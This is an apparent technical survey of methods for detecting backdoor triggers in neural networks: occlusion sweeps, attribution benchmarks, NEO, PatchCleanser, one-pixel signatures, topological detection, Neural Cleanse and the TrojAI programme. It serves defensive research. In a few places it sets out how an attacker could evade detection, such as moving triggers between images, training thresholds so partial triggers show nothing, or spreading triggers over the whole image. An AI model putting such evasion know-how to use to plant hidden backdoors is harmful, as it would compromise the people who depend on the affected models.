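Suppose an attacker has trained a traffic-sign classifier to label any sign with a small yellow square as a speed limit. On a photograph of a stop sign, the logits are 8 for "stop" and 1 for "speed limit". With the yellow square on the sign, the "speed limit" logit rises to 13. A sweep over this image might give the following values:

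| Covered region | "Stop" logit | "Speed limit" logit | Probability of "speed limit" | S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8 | 13 | 0.993 | – |
| Yellow square | 8 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.992 |
| Lettering | 5 | 13 | 0.9997 | −0.006 |
| Sky | 8 | 13 | 0.993 | 0 |

The map has a single peak, and covering that position returns the label to "stop". A backdoored model behaves normally on images without the trigger, and the covered image is nearly the same as one of those. Covering the lettering instead removes evidence for the true class, which slightly raises the model's confidence in the wrong one.

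The label may not return if the fill has the same colour as the trigger, or if the trigger lies on the part of the object needed to classify it. The window also has to hide enough of the trigger. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) shows that windows m pixels wide at stride s are certain to cover a patch completely only if the patch is at most m − s + 1 pixels wide. For a 32-pixel window at stride 16, the limit is 17 pixels. Part of a wider trigger may stay visible at every window position.

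### A test with a known answer

For most photographs, nobody knows which region a correct map should highlight. A planted trigger largely solves this problem. The experimenter has two copies of an image that differ only in the trigger, and the network gives them different labels, so the trigger must have caused the change in label.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, used planted triggers to compare 16 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 and a VGG19. The four triggers were a smiley, a clownfish, a green star and a strawberry, each a patch of 64 × 64 pixels in a 224 × 224 image, or 8% of the area. During training they put the patches in random places, varied their colours and blurred their edges, so that the networks would not just learn to react to sharp edges. In the ResNet-50, the triggers produced the intended wrong label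 92% to 98% of the time.

The test had four steps:

1. Paste a trigger into an image that does not belong to the target class.
2. Make a map with each of the 16 methods, all from the Captum library. Ten of them use gradients and six, including occlusion, perturb the image.
3. Make a reference map with 1 at every pixel of the trigger and 0 everywhere else.
4. Calculate the Pearson correlation between the two maps, pixel by pixel. A perfect match scores 1, and unrelated maps score about 0.

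Casper and colleagues repeated this with 100 images. As a baseline, they used an edge detector, which marks the outlines in an image without running the network. A method that scores no higher than this baseline is no better at finding the trigger than a program that doesn't use the network.

Occlusion was the only method that consistently beat the edge detector baseline. Five others beat it modestly on average: plain gradients, LIME, Shapley value sampling, feature ablation (which removes groups of pixels) and feature permutation (which swaps pixel values between images). Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion may not detect every kind of flaw, because it is known to perform poorly on small features, large features and sets of features. They also note that trojans are unusually strong associations, so finding one may be much easier than finding a flaw that arose by accident.

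The reference map may be incomplete for two of the triggers. The green star makes the classifier label wallets "orangutan" but is meant to have no effect on other classes, and the strawberry works only on red wolves. The "orangutan" label therefore depends on both the star and the wallet. Hiding the wallet could also lower the "orangutan" score, and a correct map would highlight both, but the reference map contains only the star.

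### Did the window fit the trigger?

Casper and colleagues do not report the window size they used for occlusion. It matters because the correlation depends heavily on the size of the highlighted area. The table shows the score of an idealised map that highlights one uniform square, centred exactly on the trigger:

| Width of the highlighted square | 64-pixel trigger | 16-pixel trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
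| 32 pixels | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 64 pixels | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| 96 pixels | 0.63 | 0.15 |

A map that highlights 64 pixels gets a perfect score for the large trigger and a poor one for the small trigger, even though it is centred on the trigger in both cases. A window suited to large triggers could therefore explain part of occlusion's lead.

A high score requires the right location, since a 64-pixel square that missed the trigger entirely would score −0.09. A good fit therefore can't explain the whole result. The shape of the maps may also matter, as it did in the ROAR tests. The reference map is a solid block, and a sweep's smooth patches resemble it more than speckled gradient maps do. Blurring all 16 maps equally and repeating the test with triggers of several sizes would show how much of the lead remains.

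### Seven methods on 36 models

Lin, Lee and Celik (2021), in *What Do You See?*, did vary the size of the trigger, and occlusion did much worse in their test. They planted triggers in 36 models based on VGG16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet. Half of the models had one trigger, a grey square 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide, either in the bottom right corner or in a random place. The other half had eight triggers each, one for each target class, which differed in colour, shape or texture.

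For each model, Lin and colleagues made maps of up to 100 images with seven methods and drew a box around the highlighted area. They calculated two main scores:

overlap = (area inside both the box and the trigger) / (area inside either)

recovery rate = (images that return to their true class when the original pixels replace those in the box) / (all images tested)

These are the recovery rates for single triggers in random places, averaged over the three networks:

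| Trigger width | Occlusion | LIME | Plain gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 pixels | 79% | 94% | 75% |
| 40 pixels | 46% | 92% | 79% |
| 60 pixels | 26% | 67% | 84% |

With the largest triggers, occlusion did far worse than plain gradients. Casper and colleagues found the opposite with triggers of almost the same size, also placed at random. The window size may explain the difference. Lin and colleagues used each method's default settings and acknowledge that other settings could give better results. If the window was too small to disable a 60-pixel trigger, the map would show little or nothing there. The low recovery rate fits this explanation, because it means the boxes left a working part of the trigger in the image.

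Lin and colleagues' own explanation is that the fixed grid of windows may not line up with a randomly placed trigger. For 60-pixel triggers in the corner, occlusion's average recovery rate was 70%. But alignment doesn't matter if the window is large enough, so the two explanations are closely related.

They conclude that only LIME, which needs no access to the network's internals, can uncover the entire trigger. LIME had the best recovery rate on 14 of the 18 models with several triggers. However, the recovery rate does not penalise a box for being too large, so a box around the whole image would restore the original photograph and score 100%. LIME's average overlap never exceeded 0.70 on any model, and it was only 0.13 to 0.18 for triggers that differed in shape. If a box contains the whole trigger and the overlap is 0.17, the box is about six times as large as the trigger. LIME may often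 have covered the whole trigger, but it also highlighted much of the surrounding area.

A planted trigger also isn't a perfect reference, since a network may need only part of it. In one of Lin and colleagues' AlexNet examples, the box covered almost all of the trigger, but the small part left uncovered still caused the wrong label.

### Restoring the clean pixels

A benchmark called BackX tests maps pixel by pixel instead of drawing a box. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, which they revised in 2025, describe the procedure:

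1. Make a map for the target class on an image that contains the trigger.
2. Select the highest-ranked pixels, for instance the top 8%.
3. Replace them with the same pixels from the clean copy of the image.
4. Run the backdoored network on the result.

One score is the share of images that still receive the target label. Another, trigger recall, is the share of the trigger's pixels that the map selected. A third score measures how far both logits have moved back to their values on the clean image:

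score = (share of the true class's loss regained)² + (share of the target class's gain removed)²

Suppose the true class has a logit of 9 on the clean image, 3 with the trigger and 6 after the replacement, so it regains half of what it lost. If the target class has a logit of 2 on the clean image, 12 with the trigger and 4 after the replacement, it loses 80% of what it gained. The score is 0.5² + 0.8² = 0.89, compared with 2 for a complete recovery. Counting both classes matters because a map could otherwise score well by lowering the target class's logit without restoring the true class's.

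Unlike the deletion score, this test largely avoids the choice of a fill, because with a perfect map it recovers a real photograph. It requires a clean copy of every image, so it can be used to evaluate maps but not as a defence.

Yang and colleagues tested nine methods, all based on gradients. They left out occlusion, LIME and other perturbation methods because these require a lot of computation and because earlier work had found them unreliable. The first reason is reasonable, but the second is weaker, since the purpose of a benchmark is to measure reliability, and occlusion had done best in the test by Casper and colleagues. Adding occlusion with a few window sizes would help explain why that test and the one by Lin and colleagues gave conflicting results.

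### Covering parts of incoming images

A user who suspects a backdoor can run a similar search on every image that the classifier receives. Udeshi, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Model Agnostic Defence against Backdoor Attacks in Machine Learning*, developed a defence of this kind, NEO, which needs only the classifier's labels and some clean images:

1. Group the image's pixels into three clusters by colour and take the centre of the largest cluster as the cover's colour.
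2. Place the cover at 400 random positions and note where the label changes.
3. Copy the pixels under the cover at each of these positions and paste them at the same place into clean images of the class that appeared when they were covered.
4. If most of the clean images change their label too, treat the pixels as a trigger.
5. Cover that position in later images and repeat the check whenever the label changes.

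Filling the cover with the image's dominant colour makes it unlikely to match the trigger, as a grey fill would on a grey object. The pasting step separates triggers from ordinary evidence. Covering the lettering on a stop sign might also change the label, but pasting that lettering into other images should rarely change their labels.

Udeshi and colleagues tested NEO on 500 traffic-sign images, 50 of which contained a trigger. The cover changed the label of 40 images with a trigger and 15 without. After the pasting step, 38 images with a trigger and 8 clean images remained, so NEO detected 76% of the triggers and falsely flagged 1.8% of the clean images. It detected 86% of the triggers in a face classifier and all of them in a digit classifier.

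Triggers appeared in 10% of the traffic-sign images, and false alarms would be a bigger problem if triggers were rarer. If one image in 1,000 had a trigger, the same rates would give 76 correct alarms and almost 1,800 false ones in every 100,000 images, so only about 4% of the alarms would be correct.

Random positions are also less reliable than a grid. Udeshi and colleagues estimate that it takes 100 random placements on average to cover a trigger almost completely. At that rate, the chance that all 400 placements miss is about 2%. NEO stops searching once it has found the trigger's position, on the assumption that the trigger is in the same place in every image. An attacker who moves the trigger from image to image could evade it.

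Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, do not look for a position at all. They make many copies of an image, disturb each one heavily in a different way, and measure the entropy of the predictions:

H = − (sum over classes c of p(c) × log₂ p(c))

Disturbing a clean image usually makes the classifier uncertain. If it gives two classes a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is 1 bit. An image with a trigger tends to keep its label as long as the trigger survives. If the target class has a probability of 0.99 and one other class has the rest, the entropy is 0.08 bits. Low entropy across the disturbed copies therefore suggests that the image contains a trigger. Gao and colleagues report no missed triggers and no false alarms in their image tests. Their method detects a trigger but does not locate it. It also relies on the trigger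 working on any image. Udeshi and colleagues list triggers limited to certain source classes as its main weakness.

### Masks that guarantee the right label

PatchCleanser is a defence against adversarial patches, which an attacker designs to fool a classifier without tampering with its training. Like NEO, it sweeps masks over the image, but for some images it can guarantee the right label, whatever the patch looks like and wherever it is.

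The user first chooses the largest patch width p to defend against and the number of mask positions k along each side. For an image n pixels wide, the stride and mask width are

s = (n − p + 1) / k, rounded up

m = p + s − 1

For a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch (2% of the area) and k = 6, the stride is 33 and the masks are 64 pixels wide. At least one of the 36 masks will cover the patch completely. The defence then works in two rounds:

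1. Apply each mask separately. If all 36 predictions agree, return that label.
2. If they disagree, take each mask whose prediction differs from the majority and combine it with every mask in turn.
3. If all the predictions with a second mask match the first mask's prediction, return that label. Otherwise discard it.
4. If no differing label passes, return the majority label.

Suppose a patch makes the classifier label a dog as "cat". Most masks leave the patch visible, so the majority label is "cat". A mask that covers the patch gives "dog", and adding a second mask still gives "dog", so the defence returns "dog". Another mask may leave the patch visible and give "fox". With that mask in place, one of the second masks will cover the patch and change the label to "dog". The predictions then disagree, so the defence discards "fox".

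This argument requires the classifier to label the clean dog correctly under every pair of masks. With 36 masks there are 666 pairs, counting each mask paired with itself. Xiang and colleagues prove that if the classifier labels all 666 masked versions of a clean image correctly, no patch of the assumed size can change the defence's prediction for that image. On ImageNet, 62.1% of the test images met this condition for patches covering 2% of the area. Accuracy on images without a patch was 83.9%.

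Xiang and colleagues developed the method for ordinary classifiers, but their proof does not depend on how the classifier was trained. The proof therefore also covers a backdoor trigger that fits inside the assumed patch, provided the backdoored model passes the check on the clean image. The user must estimate the trigger's size in advance, and a larger trigger requires larger masks. In this example, two masks can hide 16% of the image, so images with a small object are the hardest to certify.

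The first round is a coarse occlusion sweep that records the predicted label for each mask. The masks that change the label show roughly where the patch is, although covering a decisive part of the object can also change the label.

### Transformers and vision-language models

Hiding a vision transformer's patch vectors one at a time is a natural way to search for a trigger. *TrustVLA* (2026) does this with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. It maps how far hiding each vector lowers a score, then inpaints the region it locates.

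*TrustVLA* also compares this automatic search with inpainting at the trigger's known position. The difference in performance shows roughly how much improving localisation could help. If the robot still fails when the position is known, localisation can't be the only problem. Filling in the region may disturb something the robot needs for its task. For example, a trigger on the handle of a cup would be hard to remove without changing the handle.

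*When Attention Betrays* (2026) finds triggers in the same kind of model without a sweep. Its method learns what patch vectors normally look like and flags unusual ones, each of which corresponds to a region of the image. This avoids a separate run for every patch, but an unusual vector doesn't necessarily affect the robot's action, and an unfamiliar object in the scene might also be flagged. Hiding only the flagged patches and running the model again would test whether they matter, using much less compute than a full sweep.

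All these searches need an image that contains the trigger. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with a model that describes images and adds a sentence chosen by the attacker when the trigger is present. On clean images, Grad-CAM maps of the backdoored model highlighted much the same regions as maps of a clean model, so they did not reveal the backdoor.

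### Triggers spread over the whole image

Some triggers have no location to find because, like a scanner's effect on contrast, they are spread across the whole image. Casper and colleagues planted visual styles as triggers, in addition to patches. Redrawing a photograph in the style of elephant skin made their network classify it as "ice cream" every time. *IAG* (2025) attacks vision-language models with a greyish pattern that covers the whole image and is tailored to each one.

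Suppose, as a simple model of a sweep, that the target class's margin over the true class is −6 + 16v, where v is the share of the trigger that remains visible. With the whole trigger visible, the margin is 10. If the trigger is a small patch, a window that covers it lowers the margin to −6 and restores the true label. If the trigger is spread evenly over the image, a 32-pixel window hides only 2% of it and lowers the margin by about 0.3 at every position. The map is then flat, and the probability of the target class stays close to 0.9999.

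Larger windows help very little. A 64-pixel window hides 8% of the pattern and lowers the margin by 1.3. To restore the true label, the experimenter would have to hide more than 62.5% of the image, which would probably hide much of the object too.

A map without a peak is weak evidence that an image contains no trigger. A peak can also be misleading. Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) note in the preprint of *What Do You See?* that someone can build a model that makes explanation methods highlight irrelevant regions.

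For a trigger spread across the image, changing the whole image at once is a more promising test than a sweep. Mild compression or noise may destroy a faint pattern but leave the object recognisable. An image deserves a closer look if its label changes under compression that hardly affects the labels of clean images. A strong style such as elephant skin would probably survive the compression or noise, and a fragile prediction that doesn't depend on a trigger could also change.

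## Scanning a whole model for a backdoor without knowing the trigger

A company that downloads a trained classifier usually has no image that contains the trigger, and it doesn't know whether a trigger exists. It has the model and perhaps a few ordinary photographs. An occlusion sweep like the one Casper and colleagues tested can't help, because it can find a trigger only in an image that contains one.

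Trying every possible trigger isn't feasible even for tiny images. The pictures in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, are 28 × 28 pixels. A black-and-white trigger of 3 × 3 pixels can have 2⁹ = 512 patterns in 26 × 26 = 676 positions, which makes 346,112 combinations to test. For a 5 × 5 trigger there are about 19 billion. Two detectors avoid this search by changing one pixel or a small patch at a time and looking for indirect signs of a backdoor. Each passes its measurements to a second classifier, trained on other models known to be clean or backdoored.

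### The one-pixel signature

Huang, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *One-Pixel Signature*, sweep a single pixel over a default image, normally an all-black one:

1. Set one pixel to each of 256 brightness values in turn and run the network each time.
2. For every class, keep the highest probability that any of these values produced.
3. Turn the pixel black again and move to the next one.

For class k and the pixel in row i and column j, the entry is

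S_k(i, j) = max over v of p(class k | default image with pixel (i, j) set to v)

This gives one map per class, and the stack of maps is the model's signature. The sweep requires only the model's probabilities, not its weights or any real images.

Huang and colleagues describe the signature as the largest change in the prediction, but their formula records the probability itself. Suppose the network gives the black image a probability of 0.10 for "8". A pixel that can raise this to 0.33 gets a value of 0.33. A pixel that can only lower it gets 0.10, the same as a pixel with no effect, because black is one of the 256 values. Each map therefore shows only increases, added to the black image's probability. Subtracting that probability would leave just the increases.

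Some of the published values don't fit the formula. In a ten-class model the floors add up to 1, so the ten maps must average at least 0.1 at every pixel. For clean models trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in ten classes, Huang and colleagues report an average signature that peaks at only 0.025. Either that average leaves out some of the classes or the code differs from the formula, for example by subtracting the floor.

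### The cost of a signature

Scanning one MNIST model takes 28 × 28 × 256 = 200,704 passes. For a model that takes 224 × 224 images, it takes 224 × 224 × 256, or about 12.8 million passes, which is about three and a half hours at 1,000 images per second.

These figures are for changing a colour image's three channels together, as Huang and colleagues do in their experiments. Trying every combination of red, green and blue would take 16.8 million values per pixel instead of 256. However, changing the channels together tests only grey pixels, and a backdoor that responds to red only where green is absent may hardly react to them.

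Trying 16 brightness values instead of 256 also reduces the larger sweep to about 800,000 passes. The coarser sweep would miss a response confined to a narrow range of brightness, but most filters respond more gradually.

### Telling clean signatures from backdoored ones

To train the second classifier, Huang and colleagues made 300 clean models and 300 backdoored ones for each of three image collections. The triggers were random patches in random positions. For the test, they made another 300 of each kind, using as triggers small Fashion-MNIST pictures that the second classifier had never seen. For a ten-class subset of ImageNet, they used 100 models of each kind for training and 100 for testing.

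They compared the result with those of two earlier scanners, Neural Cleanse and Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), which try to reconstruct the trigger. Half of the test models were clean, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Images | One-pixel signature | Neural Cleanse | ABS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 95.7% | 60.5% | – |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.6% | 63.2% | – |
| Traffic signs | 88.5% | 60.7% | 66.3% |
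| ImageNet, ten classes | 88.7% | 54.4% | – |

The comparison favours the signature detector, which had learned from hundreds of labelled models of the same kind as the test models, while Neural Cleanse uses none. Huang and colleagues also varied the triggers' shape, size and position, even within one model, whereas Neural Cleanse assumes much simpler triggers. The table shows that the signatures contain useful information, but not that a user without labelled models should prefer them.

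On average, the signatures of backdoored models had higher peaks and varied more from pixel to pixel. The average signature peaked at 0.33 for backdoored MNIST models and 0.27 for clean ones. For traffic-sign models, the peaks were 0.08 and 0.03. The reported ImageNet peaks, 0.90 and 0.07, have by far the largest gap, although Huang and colleagues remark that the gap shrinks on more complex data. The 0.90 may therefore be a misprint for 0.09.

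The detector did less well on network designs that were missing from its training set. Huang and colleagues trained it on MNIST models of two designs and tested it on a third:

| Design in the test | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| LeNet | 85.2% ± 5.9 |
| VGG | 80.0% ± 3.6 |
| ResNet | 76.5% ± 12.1 |

These values are well above chance but 10 to 19 points below the 95.7% for a familiar design. They also come from the easiest image collection, and there is no such test for ImageNet models.

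Huang and colleagues compared black, white and average default images on only two LeNet models, one clean and one backdoored with a trigger in the upper left corner. Black and the average image both worked well, and they chose black because it requires no data. But a dark trigger is invisible on a black background, and two models are too few to determine how often this matters.

### The theoretical argument

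Huang and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why signatures should reveal a backdoor. In outline:

1. Treat the pixels and the class label as nodes in a graph, with links between variables that depend on each other directly.
2. A theorem of Hammersley and Clifford then writes the probability of a class as a product of terms, one for each clique, a group of nodes that are all linked to one another.
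3. The filters of a trained convolutional network roughly play the part of these terms.
4. A pixel in a large clique shares many filters with its neighbours, so the network is less sensitive to that pixel alone.
5. Comparing how the network responds to neighbouring pixels therefore reveals the cliques, and a trigger should leave its mark on them.

Step 3 is an analogy. Training rewards a network for correct labels, and nothing forces its filters to match the dependencies among pixels.

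The link from step 5 to the signature is also weak. Write h_p(v) for the probability of a class when pixel p has brightness v. The signature keeps only the maximum of this curve. Huang and colleagues justify this with the triangle inequality, which bounds the distance between two curves given their maxima, but the bounds are very loose. Suppose h_p(v) = 0.3v and h_q(v) = 0.3(1 − v), so that p raises the probability of the class when it is bright and q when it is dark. Both curves have a maximum of 0.3, so the signature is the same as if they were identical, although the purpose of step 5 was to compare neighbours.

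The triangle inequality also holds for any network, clean or backdoored, so it gives no reason to expect the two to differ, and the evidence for the signature comes from the experiments.

### Correlations between internal units

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks*, look inside the network instead. Like receptive field mapping, their detector perturbs the input and records internal units, but it asks which units change together rather than where each one is sensitive:

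1. Take a few clean images and make many copies, each with one pixel or small patch changed.
2. Run every copy and record the activation of each unit.
3. Calculate the correlation ρ between every pair of units across the copies, and define their distance as 1 − ρ.
4. Summarise all these distances in 12 numbers.
5. Let a small neural network classify the model as clean or backdoored from the 12 numbers.

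Step 4 uses persistent homology, a method for describing the shape of a set of points. As a threshold t rises from zero, two units become linked once their distance is at most t. When three units are all linked, the triangle between them fills in. The method records when groups merge, when loops form and when triangles fill them.

Take four units, A, B, C and D. The correlations are 0.7 for A–B and C–D, 0.6 for B–C, 0.5 for D–A, and 0.3 for the two diagonals, A–C and B–D.

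| Threshold | New links | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | A–B and C–D | Four separate units become two pairs |
| 0.4 | B–C | The pairs merge into a chain |
| 0.5 | D–A | The chain closes into a loop |
| 0.7 | A–C and B–D | Triangles fill the loop |

A group ends when it merges with another, which happens here at thresholds of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, or 0.33 on average. The loop lasts from 0.5 to 0.7, so its persistence is 0.2. The average merging threshold and the longest persistence of any loop are two of the 12 numbers.

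Suppose A is in an early layer and D in a late one. If their correlation were 0.3 instead of 0.5, the link between them would appear only at 0.7, together with the diagonals. Triangles would fill the loop as soon as it formed, so its persistence would be zero. A long-lasting loop can therefore mean that an early unit and a late unit vary together more than we would expect from the units between them.

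The amount of calculation grows quickly with the number of units. One of Zheng and colleagues' examples has 1,496 units, which form 557 million possible triangles, and doubling the number of units would multiply the number of triangles by about eight. The main step of their program took 28 seconds on average, which is manageable at that size, but a large network has to be represented by a sample of its units.

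### A sweep or a random sample

In the main text, Zheng and colleagues describe changing the value of every pixel or small patch in turn. The algorithm in their appendix instead picks a random position and a random value for each copy of the image. If there are as many copies as positions, this random selection misses about 37% of the positions.

A gap in coverage would spoil a sensitivity map but may do little harm here. The detector needs enough varied disturbances to show which units' activations change together. The correlations don't depend on which pixel changed in which copy, and the detector discards that information, so its result doesn't indicate where a trigger might be.

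### How well the topological detector works

Zheng and colleagues trained 120 to 140 models for each of four combinations of network and image collection, half of them with a backdoor. They used 80% of the models to train the detector and the rest to test it, and repeated this five times. The table shows the average AUC for telling backdoored models from clean ones, where guessing would give 0.5.

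| Models | Topological detector | Correlations only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| ResNet-18, MNIST | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

The last column is a baseline that summarises the same correlations without topology, using a handful of numbers, mainly the five largest singular values and the overall size of the matrix after removing small entries. The result shows that the topological summary is better than this one. Zheng and colleagues go too far in concluding that inspecting the correlations directly cannot reveal the difference between clean and backdoored models, because the topological numbers come entirely from those correlations.

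Each test set contained only 24 to 28 models. All the backdoors used the same trigger, a shape like a mirrored λ in a random corner, so the detector could have learned the effects of that shape. Huang and colleagues' test was harder in this respect because its triggers looked different from those in training.

A better test came from TrojAI, a US research programme on backdoor detection that published large sets of clean and backdoored models. The models in its first round classified artificial traffic signs, and the triggers were random polygons. The topological detector's AUC was 0.87 for ResNet-50 and 0.69 for DenseNet-121. It still did better than the other detectors Zheng and colleagues tried, but for DenseNet-121 it beat the next best by only 0.06. The drop could come from the varied triggers, the larger networks or both.

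### The short-cut explanation

Zheng and colleagues suggest that a backdoor creates a shortcut through the network. A trigger is a simple local pattern that early layers can recognise, and its presence alone decides the answer. A late unit could therefore vary closely with an early one, which would produce a long-lasting loop like the one in the four-unit example.

They tested this on 70 clean and 70 backdoored ResNet-18 models trained on MNIST. In the backdoored models, groups merged at lower thresholds and the longest loop lasted longer, and both differences were statistically significant. These measurements used images with triggers, but the differences remained when they used clean images with perturbed pixels.

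The evidence for short-cuts is weaker. Zheng and colleagues looked for links that skip many layers in the most persistent loops and found long ones in only about 10 of the 70 backdoored models, so the detector's high AUC must come largely from something else. They also found that groups merge earlier in backdoored models, which means that the units are more strongly correlated in general, and this doesn't require a short-cut between distant layers.

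Silencing the early unit in a long loop would directly test the suspected link. If the trigger stops working but ordinary accuracy stays intact, the loop marks a real path of the backdoor. Otherwise, the two units may only be responding to the same thing.

*Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses "shortcut" more broadly, to mean that a trigger leads almost any image to the same class. The detector looks for one perturbation that changes the label of many images, and for separate perturbations that each move a single image to a suspected class. If that class is the attacker's target, both kinds of perturbation should produce similar activations in the network's last hidden layer. This idea doesn't depend on a direct link between early and late units.

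### What the second classifier has learned

The signature detector and the topological detector both need many models already labeled clean or backdoored. For one image collection, Huang and colleagues trained 600 networks as examples for their detector. For MNIST, 25 clean and 25 backdoored models gave about the same accuracy, but detecting backdoors in traffic-sign models took 175 of each. Treating every class's map as a separate example cut the number needed to 15 of each. Even so, checking a single large model would first require training 30 similar ones. Wang and colleagues count this training among the main drawbacks of such detectors.

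Labelled models also limit what the detector can recognise. Huang and colleagues' random patches and clothing pictures look different, but both are small and randomly placed. Their results give no reason to expect the detector to recognise a trigger that changes the whole image, such as an elephant-skin style.

A subtler problem is that both groups trained their backdoored models on images with pasted patches and their clean models on ordinary images. A detector could therefore learn to recognise any model that saw patches in training, even one without a backdoor. The researchers could test for this by pasting patches into some of the clean models' training images and keeping the labels correct. If the detector flagged those models, it would be responding to patches in the training data rather than to a backdoor.

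### One pixel in place of a patch

A one-pixel change can reveal a patch trigger only if the network responds to a part of it. Suppose a backdoor depends on a unit that adds up the nine pixels of a 3 × 3 white trigger, subtracts a constant b, and outputs zero if the result is negative. On a black image:

| Constant b | One white pixel | Eight white pixels | Whole trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
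| 0 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When b = 0, every pixel of the trigger shows up in the signature. When b = 4 or b = 8, the whole trigger still activates the unit, but none of its pixels shows up individually. This resembles the "both" case for two regions, except that the sweep here starts from an empty image, so it misses the combination.

An attacker could encourage such a threshold during training by adding correctly labeled images that contain only parts of the trigger, so that the network learns to ignore anything less than the full pattern. Sweeping a small patch instead of a pixel would help a little, but the number of possible patterns grows as quickly as in the example at the start of this section.

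The topological detector partly avoids this problem because it perturbs real photographs. A photograph may already excite the unit to just below its threshold, and then one more bright pixel can activate it. This will be rare if the trigger doesn't resemble anything in ordinary images.

### Reconstructing the trigger

The main alternative is to search for the trigger by optimisation. Neural Cleanse, from 2019, looks for a mask m and a pattern δ that turn any image x into

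(1 − m) × x + m × δ

and make the network assign a chosen class to it. The search also keeps the mask as small as possible. After repeating this for every class, Neural Cleanse checks whether one class needs an unusually small mask, because a backdoor makes its target class easy to reach.

Suppose the masks for five classes cover 90, 100, 105, 110 and 20 pixels. The median is 100, and the masks differ from it by 10, 0, 5, 10 and 80 pixels. The median of these differences is 10, so the last mask's difference is eight times the median difference. Neural Cleanse flags a model when this ratio exceeds 2.

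The optimiser changes many pixels together, so it can find a trigger that no single pixel activates. It also produces a candidate trigger that a person can look at and paste into other images. However, it normally needs gradients, and its running time rises with the number of classes. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, put the time for Neural Cleanse at more than eight days for a model with 250 classes. A signature takes the same number of passes for 250 classes as for ten.

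The outlier test relies on the backdoor having a single target. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) points out that the test fails when the trigger moves every class to a different one, because all the masks are then small and none stands out. Huang and colleagues tested this case on 100 models. Their signature detector was right more than 95% of the time, while Neural Cleanse and ABS were right about half the time.

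ABS raises the activation of one network unit at a time and looks for a unit that can push the output towards one class by itself. It then reconstructs an input pattern that activates that unit. This finds backdoors that a few units control. According to Huang and colleagues, ABS is less effective when many units control the backdoor together or when the trigger works only on certain classes.

A small pattern can also reliably change the label that a clean model assigns. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) calls these weaknesses natural trojans and traces them to shortcuts in the training data, such as the grass that usually surrounds cows. They cause false alarms in any scanner that looks for easy ways to change a label.

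One remedy, Ex-Ray, compares the internal features that the reconstructed trigger changes with those that normally distinguish the two classes. If the two sets largely overlap, Ex-Ray treats the trigger as natural. For example, a pattern that makes the classifier label cats as dogs by adding dog-like ears exploits an ordinary difference between the classes. Reese and colleagues report that Ex-Ray improved accuracy by 25% for Neural Cleanse and by 17 to 41% for ABS.

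### The results of TrojAI

TrojAI began in 2020 under IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Teams submitted detectors, which NIST ran on clean and backdoored models that the teams could not see. This makes the results more trustworthy than those from tests that researchers run on their own models.

The programme settled on two approaches: trigger reconstruction and the analysis of a model's weights. Reese and colleagues call reconstruction arguably the most successful in the competition, especially as the models grew. These are the AUCs of reconstruction methods from two of the teams in the image classification rounds:

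| Round | Purdue | SRI International |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2020 | 0.91 | – |
| August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| September 2022 | – | 0.86 |

The SRI team developed several methods, including the topological detector, so the table doesn't show how well that detector did by itself. A third team, from Indiana University, scored between 0.61 and 0.71 in three of these rounds. Reconstruction can therefore work well, but its success depends heavily on the implementation.

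A detector with an AUC of 0.9 still makes many errors. If the scores of clean and backdoored models are normally distributed with equal variance, it can find about 82% of the backdoored models while flagging 18% of the clean ones.

Even these scores may overstate how well the detectors would do elsewhere, because each round came with labelled training models and the teams tuned their detectors to them. Reese and colleagues found that many detectors were robust to changes in architecture and source images but extremely sensitive to other changes, such as in learning rate, training length and trigger type. Someone who downloads a model may not know any of these details.

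Detectors also have trouble with weaker backdoors. In a round with language models, the four best detectors all had an AUC of 1.00 on backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable backdoors, their results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, but the result matters because a backdoor that works half the time can still be useful to an attacker.

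### Own tests and other people's tests

Detectors tend to do best in the papers that introduce them. Wang and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.99 for their detectors across three image collections and several kinds of trigger. When Zheng and colleagues ran one of these detectors on their own models and on those from TrojAI, its AUC was between 0.45 and 0.60. Zheng and colleagues may not have found the best settings for a rival method, but a detector that needs careful tuning for each set of models is of limited use to someone checking a single unknown model.

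Neural Cleanse did poorly in both comparisons, with an accuracy of 54% to 63% in Huang and colleagues' tests and an AUC of 0.42 to 0.64 in Zheng and colleagues'. Zheng and colleagues did not include the one-pixel signature, so neither paper compares the two sweep-based detectors. The public TrojAI models would make such a comparison easy to run, because the signature requires only forward passes and the models come with the labels that the signature's second classifier needs.

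### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Recent detectors have moved away from sweeps. Yu and colleagues examine only the weights of the final layer, where the logit of class i is

z_i = w_i · f(x) + b_i

Here f(x) is the vector of features that the earlier layers compute, and w_i and b_i are the weights and the bias for the class. A trigger adds some change δ to the features. To move an image from class j to the target t, the change must overcome the original margin:

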